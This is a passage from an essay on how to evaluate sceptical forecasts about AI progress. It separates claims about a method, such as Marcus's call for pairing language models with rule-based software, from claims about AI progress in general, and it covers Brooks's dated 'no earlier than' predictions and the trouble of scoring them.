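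Other denials are about a method. Marcus has long argued that language models will not be enough on their own and need to be combined with programs that follow explicit rules. One commenter on the Marcus dataset thought that modern coding agents already do this, since they pair a language model with ordinary software that runs and checks its work. If so, Marcus may have been right about the method, while readers who took "hitting a wall" to mean that AI would stop improving were wrong. Anyone scoring a denial has to decide whether it was about a method or about AI progress in general before looking at the outcome.

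The reason for calling something impossible matters too, as it did for perpetual motion. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and better AI won't change that. But most claims that AI will never do a job rest only on the failure of present methods. Zitron's claim that language models had reached a fundamental limit proved wrong within about two years.

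Sceptics can make their denials easier to judge by giving dates. Brooks labelled some developments "no earlier than" a certain year and others "not in my lifetime" in the predictions he began publishing in 2018, so his list includes both reverse and positive predictions. By January 2020, five predictions had come out right and none had yet proved too pessimistic or too optimistic. Two years was too short for a hard test, and a "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct even if the development never happens. Brooks saw this problem and planned to use a separate colour for developments that still had not happened years after their predicted date.
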